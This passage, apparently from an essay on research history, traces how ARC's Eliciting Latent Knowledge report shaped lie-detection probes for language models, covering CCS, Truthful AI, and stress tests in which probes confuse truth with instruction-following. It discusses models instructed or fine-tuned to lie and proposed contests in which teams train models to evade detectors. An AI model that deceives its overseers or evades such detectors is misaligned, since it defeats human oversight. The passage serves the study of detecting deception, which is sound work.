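Safety funders also supported hallucination research. Obeso and colleagues received money for their work from the Long-Term Future Fund and from a grant that Nanda directed through Manifund, a funding platform. One of these researchers had a fellowship from Anthropic. Orgad and colleagues had both an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy and money from the European Research Council.

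By contrast, German and European public funds paid for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, and Cooney's team worked for a government institute. More typically for safety research, Yoo and Skapars did their project at AI Safety Camp, which provided the computing power. Korean public research funds supported *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a paper on hallucination probes.

Safety funding also isn't the same as funding for ELK, because a donor worried about deceptive AI had reason to pay for lie detectors even if ARC had never written its report.

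### The attention that CCS received

CCS became famous among alignment researchers within weeks. In a later online discussion, one of them suggested three reasons: the ELK report had come out only a year earlier and was still exciting, many researchers thought that studying models' internals was the most promising direction, and CCS gave a clear mathematical form to the idea of truth.

These are one participant's guesses, but the first is plausible. ELK was a problem on which few experiments seemed possible, and CCS looked like progress on an easier version of it. Another researcher in the discussion had expected such a simple method to fail, and concluded from its results that average-case ELK was worth studying.

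The attention was also greater than the evidence justified. Participants complained that many readers had misunderstood why CCS worked and overrated its results. The extra attention may have helped by prompting detailed criticism from Emmons, Farquhar and others, which taught people how truth probes can go wrong. But much of the attention went to CCS itself, which most of today's lie detectors don't use.

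Burns worked without labels mainly because he wanted to supervise models whose work people can't evaluate. Christiano, Irving and others had been working on that problem since at least 2018, before ELK. Burns also thought that much theoretical alignment research focused too heavily on worst cases, a criticism that applies to ARC's approach in the ELK report.

### The claim of truthful AI

The goal may have come from *Truthful AI* rather than ELK. Owain Evans and colleagues published that paper in October 2021, two months before the ELK report. It proposed standards for what AI systems may assert and institutions to check whether they comply. Evans had also helped write TruthfulQA.

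*Truthful AI* concentrated on statements that people could check from outside. Evans and his co-authors proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", a wider category than lies, partly because it is easier to tell whether a statement is false than whether an AI believes it. The ELK report posed the harder problem of finding out what an AI knows when nobody can check. Evans's group has a better claim than ARC to having made truthfulness a goal for language models, but ARC has the better claim to having asked for a way to read a model's knowledge that doesn't depend on its statements.

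The truthful AI programme has a more direct connection to lie detectors through people. Evans co-wrote *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which used unrelated questions to detect lies, a method that had little in common with ELK's. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector on lies that GPT-3.5 told about factual questions when instructed to. The detector also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies that arose in settings such as sales.

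The two programmes weren't independent, though, so it would be a mistake to assign each later detector to only one of them. Jacob Hilton, another author of TruthfulQA, later joined ARC, and a paper by Burns and colleagues drew on research about truthful AI and also cited ELK.

### How far probes are from ARC's standard

The labelled probes in use don't solve the problem that ARC posed, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* explains one reason. If a probe is trained only on cases in which the model should answer truthfully, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the probe could learn to detect either one. A probe that detects the truth and a probe that detects the expected answer would give the same results on the training data but disagree when the task calls for a lie.

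*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found this kind of problem in many probes. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The test compared a right answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". On Llama-3.3-70B, eight of nine probes based on earlier work had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The ninth passed this test but ranked every pair backwards in another.

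The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions the model was told to answer wrongly. The new probe passed this test perfectly, along with two others for similar confusions. But passing all three tests may not be enough. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed them almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.17 when comparing true and false answers from the same character with false beliefs. Some other, unidentified confusion must explain that failure.

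Repairing one fault and then finding another resembles ARC's game between a builder and a breaker. This doesn't show that ELK inspired these tests, since in 2019 Hewitt and Liang were already looking for ways that probes could mislead. ARC differed in demanding a method that no plausible counterexample could break, and no current detector comes close to meeting that standard.

Cooney and colleagues set a demanding but different standard. They describe a "strong hope" that detectors will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. To test such claims, they suggest contests in which one team trains models to evade detectors and the other tries to catch those models. They cite research on auditing and controlling AI systems for these contests, so safety researchers could also arrive at adversarial testing through that research.

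ARC's worst case matters less if truth is simple to read. One alignment researcher replied to Burns that if truth lies along a single direction, honest answering should be easier to learn than nearly any cheating strategy in the ELK report. Labelled probes might then be good enough. The evidence so far supports this for simple facts but not for every kind of lie.

### What would have appeared without ELK

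Labelled truth probes would almost certainly have appeared by about the same time without the ELK report. Mielke's calibrator dates from 2020 and Belinda Li's probes for true propositions from June 2021, both before the report. SAPLMA followed in April 2023, and its motivation and method didn't depend on ELK.

The same argument applies to most hallucination detectors. Their designers wanted to warn users about errors, and demand for such warnings grew as more people used chatbots.

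Deception probes depended more on the alignment field, but not necessarily on ELK. In 2019, alignment researchers were already writing about models that might deceive their trainers. By October 2023, SAPLMA's dataset could supply the statements for the early deception probe that Zou's group built. That group also cites CCS, so ELK may have had some influence. Without the ELK report, similar probes would probably have arrived within a year of when they did. This is a judgement based on the dates, and no experiment could confirm it.

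It is harder to say whether CCS would have appeared without ELK. Barez and colleagues name it as an example of research motivated by AI safety, and both its component ideas and its motive had sources outside ELK. But CCS has no obvious counterpart, as labelled probes have in SAPLMA. Without ELK, CCS might have come later, or it might have appeared at the same time and attracted much less interest.

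ELK probably had its largest effect on how researchers test detectors. Few hallucination researchers had a reason to train a probe on easy questions and test it on hard ones that a model had learned to answer wrongly. In 2023, Fabien Roger's group built a related test that resembles ARC's vault example. They trained models to predict measurements that could be wrong, then checked whether probes could still recover what had happened. Without ELK, some version of these tests might still have come from other research on supervising capable AI. In 2022, Samuel Bowman's group ran experiments in which non-experts had to get good answers from a model and experts checked the results. The experiments followed a suggestion that Ajeya Cotra had made before she helped write the ELK report, so some of ELK's apparent influence may come from its authors' earlier ideas.

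The goal of separating what a model knows from what it says might also have emerged from the study of lying. Al Zami and colleagues came very close to it without citing ELK or CCS. In part of Liars' Bench, lies and honest answers can be the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", so the only relevant difference is whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami's team took 60 questions that a large model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials after every question and computed the mean-difference direction between the two sets.

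This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen and not on Gemma. Al Zami and colleagues say this isn't enough to show that the direction measures the model's knowledge, partly because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. They base the approach on the definition of a lie. Anyone who takes that definition seriously will eventually want to measure belief separately from speech, so researchers would probably have arrived at this goal without ELK. But their definition comes from Liars' Bench, and one of its creators had cited the ELK report for the same goal in 2023, so even this work is not fully independent of ELK.
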